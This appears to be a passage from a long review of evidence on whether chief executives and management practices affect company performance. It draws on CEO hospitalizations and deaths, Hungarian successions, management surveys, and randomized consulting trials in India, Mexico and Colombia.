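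A chief executive's 10-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average level. Companies also invested less and became more likely to run into financial distress. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers were hospitalized. Time in hospital understates time away from work, since Danish employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who are not hospitalized.

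Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether trouble at the company was causing the chief executive's illness. They obtained the same result using only diagnoses that doctors do not link to stress, and again using only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would wait until a quiet period to seek treatment. Poor performance in one year also did not predict a hospital stay later. Chief executives of thriving companies might also hurry back to work, so the researchers replaced each person's actual length of stay with a prediction based on how often patients across Denmark stay long with the same condition.

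This is the most convincing evidence that chief executives affect profits, but it measures how much profits fall when the usual leader is absent, not how much they would rise under a better one. Strategic decisions rarely affect reported profits within a year, so the fall probably comes mostly from everyday work that did not get done, such as negotiations with a customer or a bank.

### Sudden deaths and share prices

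When a chief executive dies, the company has to find a permanent replacement at a time the board did not choose. Jenter and colleagues found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. In 152 cases the death was sudden, as in a car accident or plane crash, so the share price had not already adjusted to an illness. The researchers measured the abnormal return, which is the change in the share price minus the change expected from the movement of the whole market.

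The average abnormal return was −1.7 percent on the day of the announcement and −1.0 percent over the four days around it, though the four-day figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most earlier studies, many of which covered only a few dozen chief executives, also found averages near zero. But reactions varied widely. The price fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth.

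The reactions varied with the kind of leader and company:

| Who died, or where | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founder | −5.9% |
| Old founder | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Company listed within the last six years | −4.0% |
| Company listed for longer | +0.7% |

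A rise in the share price means that shareholders preferred the expected successor. They might just expect to pay the successor less, but Jenter and colleagues found that changes in pay explained little, as did the speed and type of succession. Age, size and the other characteristics also explained only a small part of the variation, so investors were probably reacting mostly to what they knew about the individual.

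The investors were often right. Return on assets later fell relative to similar companies where share prices had reacted worst, and rose where they had reacted best. Over three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. This is evidence against the view that shareholders simply imagine the importance of chief executives.

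After a leader's sudden death, return on assets fell by only 0.1 points on average, but the typical change, up or down, was 1.3 points larger than at comparison companies. This extra spread gives a rough estimate of how much leaders differ. Suppose a company's return on assets would ordinarily change by 5 points in either direction over the same period, and so changes by 6.3 points after a sudden death. If the changes follow a bell curve and the extra variation is independent of the rest, the extra part has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. It reflects the difference between two people, the old leader and the new one, so dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for individual leaders. This estimate would be 2.7 points if the ordinary change were 3 points, and 4.2 points if it were 8.

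These figures are surprisingly close to the 2.9 and 3.7 points from the adjusted ANOVA and multilevel estimates of the CEO effect, even though boards did not choose when these changes happened. The calculation may overstate the differences among leaders, because some companies cope worse than others with a death. It understates them if boards look for successors who resemble the person who died. With only 152 deaths, it could also be far off by chance.

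Jenter and colleagues found no unusual change in the average or spread of performance after leaders died following a known illness. This may be why Fee and colleagues found so little change in their sample of 109 deaths, which combined these deaths with sudden ones. A board with months of warning can prepare a successor, though the illness may harm performance before the death.

### What a share price can measure

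In an unusually dramatic case, Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned unexpectedly in November 2026. By 20 November the share price had fallen 28 percent, from $173.73 to $125.53. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and the price rose 31 percent that day to $165.05. Clark Center's *In and Out at Nvidia* (2026) reports a poll, taken before his return, that asked finance professors whether the market-adjusted fall was a credible estimate of how investors had revised Nvidia's prospects under its next chief executive. Weighted by confidence, 59 percent agreed and about a quarter disagreed.

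Even those who agreed did not necessarily mean that the fall measured Huang's skill. John Campbell of Harvard noted that he took the question to include the news that had led to the departure. Huang had left during a scandal, while Congress was investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia thought that the reaction also reflected Huang's personal ties to the US administration. Those ties mattered again when he returned. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and said his administration had no national security concerns about it. The rebound therefore reflects both Huang's return and political reassurance for the company.

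Investors can also react too little, at least on the day a leader leaves. Lifshitz-Kliger (2026), in *The Nvidia Effect* on the Israeli news site ynet, describes new research finding that the departures of star chief executives in most cases did limited damage to the share price and no significant long-term damage to performance. Apple's shares were fairly calm on the day Steve Jobs resigned in 2011, but he had been on medical leave for seven months, so investors had already had time to allow for his departure. A share price reaction reflects only what is new in an announcement, and it compares the old leader with the expected successor, not with an average chief executive.

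### Real and fake successions in Hungary

Listed companies are a small minority of businesses. In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) used administrative records on all Hungarian firms and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022 to study how much productivity changes when a better or worse chief executive takes over. This is hard to measure because the only evidence of a chief executive's quality is usually the firm's performance during a short tenure, which partly reflects luck.

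Judging chief executives by their firms' results can make equally good leaders look very different. Suppose, for example, that all chief executives are equally good and a firm's productivity varies from year to year by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The average over a four-year tenure then has a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 14 percent. If a researcher labels each successor "better" or "worse" according to which tenure had the higher average, the better ones will appear to raise productivity by about 11 percent and the worse ones to lower it by about 11 percent, a gap of 22 or 23 points due entirely to luck.

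Koren and colleagues measure this false effect using firms that kept the same chief executive. They assign each firm a fake succession at a random date, then run the same analysis on the fake successions as on the real ones. Any apparent jump at a fake succession must come from luck and measurement error, so they subtract it from the jump at real successions to estimate the causal effect.

Unlike Fitza's random numbers, the fake successions use the histories of real firms, so they contain lasting luck. But firms that keep one chief executive for a long time may have calmer histories than firms that change leaders, in which case the fake successions would remove too little luck. Owners may also make other changes when they appoint a new chief executive.

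Koren and colleagues estimate that a firm's productivity rises by 3 percent when a better chief executive takes over and falls by 2 percent when a worse one does. Profit can change by a much larger percentage. If a firm sells goods for 100 and spends 95, producing and selling 3 percent more with the same inputs would raise its profit from 5 to 8, and a 2 percent fall would cut it to 3.

In the same study, changes of chief executive contributed 30 percent of the growth in the variance of new firms' productivity during their first ten years. So leaders seem to matter considerably for which young firms pull ahead, even though one succession typically has a modest effect.

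Koren and colleagues assume that owners make the strategic decisions and the chief executive makes only operational ones. Under this assumption, the 3 percent measures how well a new chief executive runs the business that the owners have set up, and the value of choosing a better market or closing a bad division would be credited to the owners. The assumption fits a small firm whose owner hires a manager more closely than it fits a listed company whose chief executive proposes the strategy. If it is even roughly right for Hungary, though, the study doesn't set an upper limit on the value of better strategy.

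In the same project, *A Random-Effects Model Reveals Strong Positive Sorting in CEO Labor Markets* (2026) uses Hungarian data from 1990 to 2018 to examine whether strong firms attract strong leaders, a question the variance studies leave open. The usual method, which estimates a separate average for every firm and every chief executive, gives a correlation of −0.6 between the quality of firms and of their leaders, which would mean that better managers tend to run worse firms. This can result from estimation error, because when a firm's quality is slightly overestimated, the quality of its chief executives is underestimated. A model that estimates only the overall spread and correlation of the two qualities gives +0.7.

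If that is right, larger samples alone will not separate the effects of leaders from those of companies. The multilevel and ANOVA estimates in the previous section agreed only under the assumption that strong companies do not systematically attract strong leaders, and in Hungary they apparently do. The new model also implies that perfectly matching the best chief executives to the best firms would raise the country's output by about 6 percent, without making any of the executives better.

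The effect is larger when the new leader differs more from the old one. *Expatriate and Local CEOs* compares Hungarian firms that received an expatriate chief executive after a foreign takeover with those that received a local one. The expatriates raised productivity by 13 percent and domestic sales by 47 percent. Much of the benefit came in sectors that do not trade abroad, which suggests that the expatriates' advantage was general management skill rather than knowledge of export markets. Foreign owners chose which firms got an expatriate, so some of the gap may reflect their plans for those firms.

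### Shuffling the leaders

Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler developed a different placebo test in *Leadership or Luck?* (2021), which covers politics, business and sports. Suppose a team had three coaches, who served for three, five and two seasons. Berry and Fowler keep the team's results in their original order but shuffle the tenures, so that the two-season coach might come first. They then recalculate how much of the variation in results the coaches explain. They repeat this many times, shuffling all the teams each time, to see how much coaches would appear to explain by luck. If the real tenures explain more of the variation than 95 percent of the shuffled versions do, luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

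The results stay in their real order, so the shuffled versions keep any lasting luck, as the fake Hungarian successions do. The method does not rely on deaths or accidents, so researchers can apply it to any organization with a record of its leaders and results. In a separate study of American sports, Berry and Fowler estimated that coaches account for roughly 20 to 30 percent of the variation in teams' success.

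Shuffling does not solve the problem of timing, however. Teams tend to dismiss coaches at the bottom of a slump, so the real tenures break at turning points in the results, while most shuffled ones do not. The real coaches can then explain more of the variation in results than the shuffled ones, even if all the coaches are equally good. Sudden deaths are therefore still better evidence, though they are much rarer.

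### Where one person has the power to act

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken identified 57 national leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War, and compared their countries' economic growth before and after. As with the share prices, they tested whether growth changed by an unusual amount in either direction, since some of the leaders had been good for the economy and others bad. Growth did change unusually, and a leader one standard deviation better raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect came from autocracies, especially those with few constraints on the ruler, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

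Companies show a similar pattern. Danish chief executives' hospital stays did the most harm in family firms and firms without boards, and share prices reacted most strongly to the deaths of founders. Bianchi and Luomaranta's *Agency Costs in Small Firms* (2021) found that productivity in Finnish firms rises substantially when the chief executive gains majority ownership or the majority owner becomes chief executive. To check whether owners were simply taking over at promising moments, the study looked at changes of chief executive that followed a spouse's illness. The effect was stronger in medium-sized private firms. Owners who run their firms keep most of the gains from running them well, so the rise in productivity may reflect greater effort as much as greater authority.

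Concentrated power makes the leader's quality matter more, for better or worse, as with private ownership in Sweden. This is why share prices jumped when old founders died and fell when young founders died.

Young firms also depend heavily on individuals. Jenter and colleagues cite studies of new businesses in Norway and the United States in which an entrepreneur's death severely hurt survival, growth and profitability. Some of that loss comes from things other than decisions, since a start-up that loses its founder may also lose its main engineer or its only contact with a customer. Another study they cite found that executives' deaths in Italy hurt companies only where the local labor market had few people who could replace them.

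Leaders seem to matter least where many others share control. Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun followed the chief executives of English public hospitals in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2018). These hospitals are large and complex, but the government sets many of their targets and doctors have much say in how they work. Janke and colleagues found little evidence that individual chief executives changed their hospitals' performance, even though some consistently earned more than others wherever they worked.

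Short tenures may be part of the explanation. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, a study of how chief executives spend their working days, found that new chief executives took three years to make a difference to a company. English hospital chief executives often stay for only about that long, so many would have left before their decisions could show up in the results.

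## What surveys of management practice and strategy-making find

Comparing leaders shows how much results vary with the person in charge, but not what the better ones do differently. Several economists have tried to find out by asking managers how they run their organizations and comparing the answers with performance. Their largest project, the World Management Survey, covers how factories are run day to day. A much smaller survey asks chief executives how they make strategic decisions.

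### Scoring how a factory runs

*Measuring and explaining management practices across firms and countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) introduced the survey with 732 medium-sized firms in four countries. The survey had grown to 11,383 firms in 34 countries by the time of *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016).

An interviewer telephones a plant manager, who is senior enough to know the whole factory but still close to the daily work, and asks about 18 practices for around 45 minutes. The practices cover monitoring, such as whether the factory tracks its output and acts on problems, as well as setting targets and hiring, promoting and rewarding staff. The interviewer scores each practice from 1 to 5 on a grid that the consultancy McKinsey helped develop.

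The plant managers do not know that they are being scored, and the interviewers know nothing about the company's results. Interviewers ask open questions, such as how the factory monitors production, because asking whether it does so every day invites a yes. They later ask whether a visitor walking around could tell how each person was performing. About 41 percent of the companies agreed to take part, and companies with better results were no more likely to agree.

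The scores are still noisy. In 222 companies, a second interviewer questioned the manager of a different plant, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.51. Roughly half of the variation in scores therefore comes from interview error or real differences between plants of the same company.

### Productivity, profit and survival

Companies with higher scores did better on every measure Bloom and colleagues examined. Those scoring one standard deviation above average produced 37 percent more per worker. That gap shrank to 16 percent after the researchers accounted for capital, staff education and other company characteristics. Companies with higher scores also earned more on their capital, grew faster, had higher stock market values relative to their assets and went bankrupt less often.

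These comparisons do not show that the practices cause the results. A profitable company can afford better systems, and managers at a thriving company may describe its routines more generously. Bloom and colleagues therefore tracked the same companies across survey years. Companies whose scores improved tended to become more productive, though this link was weaker than the one across companies. Noise in the scores alone would weaken the link somewhat, because noise makes up a larger share of changes in scores than of the scores themselves.

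With another method, which accounts for companies investing more when they expect to be more productive, the difference in productivity was about 11 percent per standard deviation in management scores. A randomized trial in Indian textile firms found a 10 percent gain from the same improvement in scores. The agreement between these two estimates is the best reason to think that the practices themselves raise productivity.

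Bloom and colleagues estimate that management practices account for about 30 percent of the differences in total factor productivity (the output a company gets from given amounts of labor and capital), both between countries and between companies at the 90th and 10th percentiles within a country. The research program PEDL (2017) reports earlier estimates from the same project: a quarter of the average gap between the United States and other countries, and a third of the gap between strong and weak companies in the United States and Britain.

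If scores and productivity both follow bell curves, a 30 percent share of the gap means that a score one standard deviation higher raises productivity by 0.3 standard deviations, so scores account for 9 percent of the variance in productivity. That lies between the low and high estimates of the CEO effect, 4 and 22 percent, so routine practices seem to matter about as much as the choice of chief executive. The comparison is rough because the CEO estimates concern return on assets rather than productivity, and because chief executives influence their companies' routines.

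### Most of the variation is among neighbors

American companies have the highest average scores, and African ones have some of the lowest. Country explains 13 percent of the variation in scores, and industry explains another 10 percent. The other 77 percent is between companies in the same country and industry. Judging by the repeat interviews, up to 49 of those 77 points could be noise or differences between plants. That would leave at least 28 points of real differences between similar companies, more than the 23 points that country and industry explain together.

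Bloom and Van Reenen attribute about half of the long tail of badly managed companies to low competition and the custom of handing family firms to the eldest son. Plants owned by foreign multinationals score well in almost every country, so good management practices seem to transfer between countries.

Sales and productivity keep rising up to the top of the scale, where they should level off or fall if high scores suited only some companies. There is some evidence, though, that McKinsey's idea of good practice does not suit every company. Companies in research-intensive industries put relatively more into managing people, and those with a lot of machinery put more into monitoring.

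Bloom and colleagues point out that these practices concern operations and staff, unlike the acquisitions and other strategic choices that Bertrand and Schoar studied. A factory that tracked every machine and promoted its best workers would score highly even if nobody wanted its products. The survey shows how much a company can gain by doing its existing work better, but not by choosing different work.

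### Interviewing executives about strategy

In *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (2020), Yang, Christensen and colleagues adapted the method to strategic decisions. They interviewed 262 senior executives of manufacturers in the United States, Britain and Canada, all alumni of Harvard Business School. About three-quarters were chief executives, and most of the others held posts such as chief operating officer. To keep the interviews focused on real decisions, each executive named three typical strategic changes from the previous five years. The most common were new products or lines of business, followed by large capital investments.

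The interviewers scored 14 practices from 1 (informal and intuitive) to 5 (structured and based on evidence), in three groups:

- **Formalization** (three practices): whether the executive can say what the company is trying to achieve, which markets it gives priority to and how it differs from its competitors.
- **Development** (six practices): whether the company looks for opportunities before trouble forces it to, uses evidence, states its assumptions where evidence is missing, compares alternatives and invites objections, all in regular and well-prepared meetings.
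- **Implementation** (five practices): whether it plans for practical obstacles and resistance, explains the strategy to staff, compares results with the original assumptions and learns from surprises.

A structured process does not have to be bureaucratic. In Leeds School of Business' *The secret behind successful CEOs*, Mu-Jeung Yang cites Procter & Gamble under A.G. Lafley, where discussions centered on a few questions, such as where to invest and what would have to be true for the plan to work.

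Executives' average scores ranged from 1.56 to 3.89, and their industries explained almost none of the differences. They did best at saying how their companies differed from competitors (3.68) and worst at anticipating obstacles (2.09) and resistance (1.94). Companies with a clearly formulated strategy were no better than others at the implementation practices. In the World Management Survey, by contrast, a company that is good at one practice is usually good at the others. Many of these companies were well prepared to formulate a strategy but not to carry it out, which matters if a good decision improves outcomes only when the organization implements it.

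### Growth that came first

Companies with a strategy score one standard deviation above average had almost twice as many employees as companies with an average score. In tax records held by the US Census Bureau, which covered about 200 of the companies, they had 58 percent more employees and their workforces grew 4.7 percentage points faster per year. Over five-year periods, they grew 9.5 points more in total. Growing 4.7 points faster every year would compound to more than 20 points, so the annual figure probably overstates the lasting difference.

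The timing of the data makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The Census records ended in 2016 and the interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, so all the measured growth came before the scores. The structured process may already have been in place during that growth, since the average executive had held the post for almost 14 years. But a growing company also needs more formal meetings and can afford more analysis. Yang and colleagues describe these links as correlations.

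Hindsight is also a problem, because the executives knew how their decisions had turned out, even though the interviewers did not ask about performance. Given the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, an executive may remember a successful expansion as more deliberate than it was. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this error by asking for details whenever an answer suggested a structured process. Plant managers describing this week's routines are less prone to this error.

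The sample is also a select group. It consists of Harvard alumni who run established manufacturers, and only 30 percent of those invited took part. Yang and colleagues argue that approaches must vary even more among executives in general, which is plausible, but the link with performance may not be the same in that wider group. The interviews also missed executives who lost their jobs because their strategies ruined their companies. The resulting bias depends on whether intuitive or structured executives fail more often.

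### Does the link follow the executive or the company?

The final version of the study, *How Do Chief Executive Officers Make Strategy?* (*Management Science*, 2025), adds that companies with more structured strategy practices are more profitable and that their advantage is larger in industries where strategy is more complex. This advantage appears to come from appointing chief executives with a structured style rather than from lasting characteristics of the companies.

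This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which companies that have always been strong happen to favor structured processes. But a board may still have decided to professionalize the company, funded the effort and then hired a methodical executive to carry it out, a sequence that Fee and colleagues' evidence suggests is common.

The Mises Institute's *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?*, a commentary with the same title as the 2020 paper, argues that the score for structured strategy-making does not capture strategic insight, so a company could score highly and still choose a poor strategy. It adds that structure may slow a company down when conditions are very uncertain. Yang and colleagues did find that executives with higher scores took roughly 25% longer over each decision, but these executives also made more decisions and took no longer to carry them out.

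### A new strategy course in 1983

Yang and colleagues used a change in Harvard's teaching as a natural experiment to study why some executives are more structured than others. Until the early 1980s, the required strategy course taught general management skills and avoided standard frameworks. In 1983 Michael Porter took over the course and rebuilt it around analyzing competition from rivals, possible entrants, substitute products, suppliers and customers, with much less attention to carrying strategies out. Students who graduated just before and just after the change were probably similar in other respects, so a sudden difference between them is likely to come from the course.

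Graduates from after the change scored 0.85 standard deviations higher on choosing their markets deliberately and distinguishing themselves from competitors, but about 1.2 standard deviations lower on implementation. Both differences appeared decades after graduation, but they come from only 36 executives who graduated within about three years of the change. Among all 185 MBA graduates in the sample, the gain was 0.58. The loss was either 0.60 or 0.13, depending on the shape of the long-run trend the researchers assumed, and only the larger figure was statistically significant.

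The gain is therefore better supported than the loss, and because the group is so small, both could easily be overestimates. The comparison is evidence that training can change how executives make strategy, but it does not show that the change made their companies more successful, because the 2020 paper does not compare company results before and after 1983.

### How chief executives spend their week

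For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun had their team telephone 1,114 chief executives of manufacturers in six countries, or the executives' assistants, every day for a week. The team recorded each activity of more than 15 minutes, including how many people took part and which departments they came from, rather than asking executives to judge their own methods.

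An algorithm then looked for activities that tended to appear in the same diaries and identified two patterns. Chief executives whom the researchers call "managers" visited factories and met production staff and suppliers one at a time. "Leaders" spent more time with other top executives and in meetings that brought several departments together. Most chief executives were a mixture, and each received a score between 0 and 1.

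Companies whose chief executives scored one standard deviation closer to the leader end had 7 percent higher sales from the same labor and capital. Companies that hired leaders had not been performing better beforehand, and their productivity rose gradually after the appointment. This timing is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, though a board's change of direction could produce the same pattern.

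In the model that best fits Bandiera and colleagues' data, some companies need a manager and others need a leader, but there are too few leaders for the companies that need one. About 17 percent of companies have the wrong type. The rate is 36 percent in the poorer countries and 5 percent in the richer ones. A manager who copied a leader's calendar might do worse, since the behavior may work only for someone with the right personality.

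The diaries record who met whom but not what they decided, so a meeting of department heads could have been about choosing a new market or sorting out a late delivery. The study therefore shows that something chief executives do besides supervising production is linked to performance, but it does not show that this activity is strategy-making.

### Strategy and routine compared

The three surveys measure different things, and their results are not in the same units.

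| Survey | Who answered | What a high score means | What went with a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Management Survey (Bloom and colleagues) | Plant managers at 11,383 companies | Good operating and staff routines | 11 to 16 percent more output from the same labor and capital |
| Strategy survey (Yang and colleagues) | 262 Harvard alumni | A structured way of making and carrying out strategy | 58 to 92 percent more employees; faster growth |
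| Diary study (*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*) | 1,114 chief executives or their assistants | Time spent coordinating top executives and departments | 7 percent higher sales from the same labor and capital |

The strategy survey reports the largest differences, but company size is the outcome most open to reverse causation, because being large is a reason to have a formal strategy process. The evidence for management routines is much stronger because it covers thousands of companies, adjusts for their inputs, and agrees with a randomized trial.

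These findings do not show that routines matter more than strategy, because about 70 percent of the productivity gap remains after accounting for management practices, and nobody knows how much of that comes from strategic choices and how much from technology, location or luck. In the strategy survey, development practices, which are the closest to decision-making itself, had the strongest link with company size. Implementation practices had no clear link once the researchers controlled for the other two groups of practices. Among companies in both the diary study and the World Management Survey, the chief executive's behavior and the quality of the routines were each independently linked to performance, so good routines do not fully explain what a chief executive contributes.

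Improving routines can also be a strategic decision. Bloom and colleagues estimate from their panel that management practices cost slightly more to change than physical capital, and that they decay by about 13 percent a year without upkeep. Overhauling how a company monitors its work and rewards its staff therefore takes years and affects most of what the company does afterwards. Few boards would group such an overhaul with acquisitions, so it is a good candidate for the "hidden" strategic decisions that Lovallo and Sibony describe.

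## What consultants change, in randomized trials and in company records

Companies often hire management consultants to carry out an overhaul of this kind, so studies of consulting can test whether outside help changes an organization and its results. Economists have randomly assigned consulting to companies in India, Mexico and Colombia. Nobody has run such a trial with the large companies in rich countries that buy most strategy advice, and the best evidence about them comes from Belgian tax records.

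### Five months in the mills

In 2008 a team of economists began giving free consulting to cotton weavers near Mumbai. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported the effect on productivity in *Does management matter?* (2013). This is the Indian trial whose results agreed so well with the World Management Survey.

Only 17 companies took part, with 20 of their 28 plants in the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 11 companies to the full treatment and the other six to a comparison group. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on the same companies, reports that they had about 270 employees on average, which put them in the top 1 percent of Indian manufacturers, and that each was owned and run by a family.

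J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, describes mills with dirty floors and no system for storing yarn. Checking and mending faulty cloth took up 19 percent of the workforce. Nearly all the treated plants recorded defects, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

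The consultants came from a large international firm and worked in three phases:

1. **Diagnosis, one month, all plants.** They spent about 15 days in each plant, assessed how managers ran it, set up measurements of output, quality and stock, and left a detailed report with recommendations.
2. **Implementation, four months, treated plants only.** They spent another 15 days a month in each plant, helping managers introduce as many as possible of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Examples are analyzing defects every day, maintaining looms before they break, and paying bonuses for performance.
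3. **Measurement, until November 2011, all plants.** They collected data and gave about a day and a half of light advice a month, mainly to keep the plants cooperating.

The comparison plants therefore received the same diagnosis and recommendations as the treated ones, but had nobody to help them act on the report.

By August 2010 the treated plants had raised the share of the 38 practices they used by 38 percentage points, and the plants that received only the report had raised theirs by 12 points. The report alone had some effect, since more than 100 other mills around Mumbai did not change their practices on average over roughly the same period.

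### What the practices were worth

Within a year, output in the treated plants was 9.4 percent higher than in the comparison plants. Quality defects fell by a little under half, so the plants scrapped less cloth, and regular maintenance kept the looms running for longer. The plants also needed fewer menders and held less stock. Because they produced more with fewer inputs, their total factor productivity rose by 16.6 percent.

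The researchers estimated that this raised each plant's annual profit by $325,000. In a revised version of the 2018 paper, Bloom and colleagues put the one-year return at 130 percent of the consulting's market cost, which implies a price of about $250,000 per plant. Few companies would have turned down the consulting if they had believed these figures in advance.

With so few companies, a couple of unusually lucky or unlucky ones could distort the comparison. The researchers allowed for this with permutation tests, which shuffle the label "treated" among the companies, much as Berry and Fowler shuffled coaches' tenures. There are 12,376 ways to pick 11 companies out of 17, enough for a meaningful test, and the effect on practices passed it. But a permutation test cannot fix a biased measurement, and the consultants who introduced the practices also scored them and collected the production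 figures, so a skeptic could discount the scores a little. The rise in output is harder to attribute to bias because it was taken from the plants' own production records.

The 16.6 percent is also an underestimate of the whole package's effect if the comparison plants gained anything from their reports. No one measured productivity in mills that received no consulting at all.

### Why the owners had not done it already

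Lack of information seems to be the main reason the owners had not already adopted simple routines that could pay for themselves within a year, though J-PAL calls the evidence speculative. They knew about some of the practices, such as measuring defects and machine breakdowns, but did not believe these would raise profits. They had often never heard of others, such as daily factory meetings and written operating procedures.

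Many directors still doubted the consultants' recommendations after receiving them. Seeing changes work in their own factories did much more to persuade them than a report from a leading consultancy. The consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and stock in one part of a factory, then extended them after the directors had seen the results. Most plants took on the harder changes to operations and staffing only after that.

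### What was left in 2017

The research team returned in January 2017. People at the consultancy where two of the researchers had once worked said such improvements lasted about three years. Before the visit, the researchers and consultants each wrote down a prediction, and on average they expected a steeper decline than they found.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
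| Treated plants (diagnosis and four months of help) | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Comparison plants (diagnosis only) | 28% | 40% | 32% |

By 2017, the treated plants had lost 40 percent of their gain in management practices and the comparison plants 66 percent. The treated plants were still 14 points ahead, down from 20 in 2011. After adjusting for each plant's 2008 score, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the extra help raised scores by about 20 points in both years. They calculate that the treated plants lost about 6 percent of their gain a year over eight years, roughly half the 13 percent annual decay that the World Management Survey data implied.

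The treated plants received about 75 days of consulting in the first five months and ended 21 points above where they had started. The comparison plants received 15 days and ended 4 points up. Hands-on help may therefore not be a better kind of consulting than a report. The treated plants received five times as much consulting and had about five times as much lasting change, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the amount. It does show that when consultants delivered a diagnosis with recommendations and left the rest to the client, the resulting changes had almost disappeared within a few years.

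Every treated plant improved between 2008 and 2011 and then slipped. None entered the cycle of continuous improvement that admirers of Toyota's factories hope for. The arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices they dropped. Directors also dropped practices when other business took up their time or when they decided that a practice was not worth the trouble.

The practices that plants dropped were mostly wall displays, written procedures and routines that needed a manager's daily attention, such as meetings about defects. Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. These included recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and preventive maintenance, which are closely tied to the improvements in quality and stock that owners had seen.

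Directors of treated companies also copied good practices to plants where the consultants had never worked, and by 2017 those plants scored as well as the treated ones. The researchers found no case of a comparison company learning from a treated one.

It is less certain how much of the productivity gain lasted. The researchers could not obtain full accounts in 2017, so they measured looms per employee, which is higher when machines break down less. Treated companies were 51 percent ahead on this measure. Using the relation between looms per employee and output per worker in 113 local firms, the researchers inferred that labor productivity was 35 percent higher. But a company can also raise looms per employee by buying more automatic looms, in which case the researchers would be attributing the effect of new machinery to the consultants. Treated companies had hired more consultants at their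 own expense since 2011, which suggests that they valued the experience. They had also become more systematic in marketing, which the original consultants had not worked on.

### Small firms in Puebla

The Indian practices concerned operations, where the right answer was already known. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2012) reports a trial that came closer to business strategy, covering 432 firms in the Mexican state of Puebla that had applied for subsidized consulting. The firms had 14 full-time employees on average, and most of their owners were not professional managers.

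The researchers randomly chose 150 of the firms and offered each a consultant from one of nine local consultancies for four hours a week over a year. The market price was about $57 an hour, or $11,856 for the year, and the state government paid 70 to 90 percent of it. The program was meant to last two years but lost its funding after one.

The consultants looked for whatever was stopping a firm from growing, suggested remedies and helped the owner apply them. Nearly all of the eight firms that the researchers examined closely began by deciding what the business was for and setting goals. Most then worked on their accounts, who was responsible for what, and how to sell. Some went on to pricing or the number and location of their shops, which are strategic decisions for a firm of that size.

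Only 80 of the 150 firms accepted the offer, and most of those that declined said they could no longer afford even the subsidized fee. Owners who accept may be more ambitious or richer than those who decline, so the sound comparison is between all 150 firms that received the offer and the 282 that did not.

In the 2012 working paper, firms offered consulting had monthly sales about 80 percent higher and profits 120 percent higher, with no significant change in the number of employees. The abstract of the published article (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar 2018) omits these figures. It reports gains in total factor productivity and return on assets, and an increase of about 50 percent in employees and in the wage bill that persisted five years after the program.

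The early figures came from a survey in which owners reported last month's sales. Sales varied so much among these firms that exceptional months at a few of them could change the average a great deal. The employment figures are more trustworthy because they come from social security records, which do not depend on an owner's memory or cooperation. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Boosting Firms’ Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services* explains that the researchers obtained these records for two years before the study and five years after it. Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year (with a Consultant) Makes* (2018) reports that staff grew by 57 percent and wages by 72 percent, while the average comparison firm stayed about the same size.

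Even so, the effect is suspiciously large. If 50 percent is the average over all 150 firms, and the 70 that declined grew no more than the comparison group, then the 80 that accepted must have almost doubled in size, which is a lot to credit to about 200 hours with a consultant. Social security records also count only registered employees, so some of the growth could come from owners registering existing staff, perhaps because they were now keeping proper accounts. The direction of the effect is credible, but the estimate is probably too high.

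It is also unclear what the consultants changed. Firms offered consulting did more marketing and were more likely to keep formal accounts, but the researchers found no consistent pattern in other business processes. The owners scored higher on an index of "entrepreneurial spirit", which covers drive and confidence in their ability to control the firm's success. Dean Karlan told Kellogg Insight that the consultants might have taught owners skills that led to growth, which then made them more confident, or might have given them the confidence to make hard decisions they already knew were right. He also wondered why the consultants' own firms were not growing quickly if they were so good at making other firms grow.

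### Cheaper advice

Weekly visits to a single firm are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to deliver the same help. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (2022), Leonardo Iacovone, William Maloney and David McKenzie compared intensive one-to-one consulting with small-group consulting among Colombian makers of car parts. Both methods improved management practices by a similar amount, 8 to 10 percentage points, but group consulting cost about a third as much.

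If a group session works as well as a private one, much of the private consultant's help is not specific to the client. That fits the Indian trial, in which every plant worked toward the same 38 practices. Group sessions would probably not match private ones for choosing a market, because competitors in the same room would be wise to choose differently.

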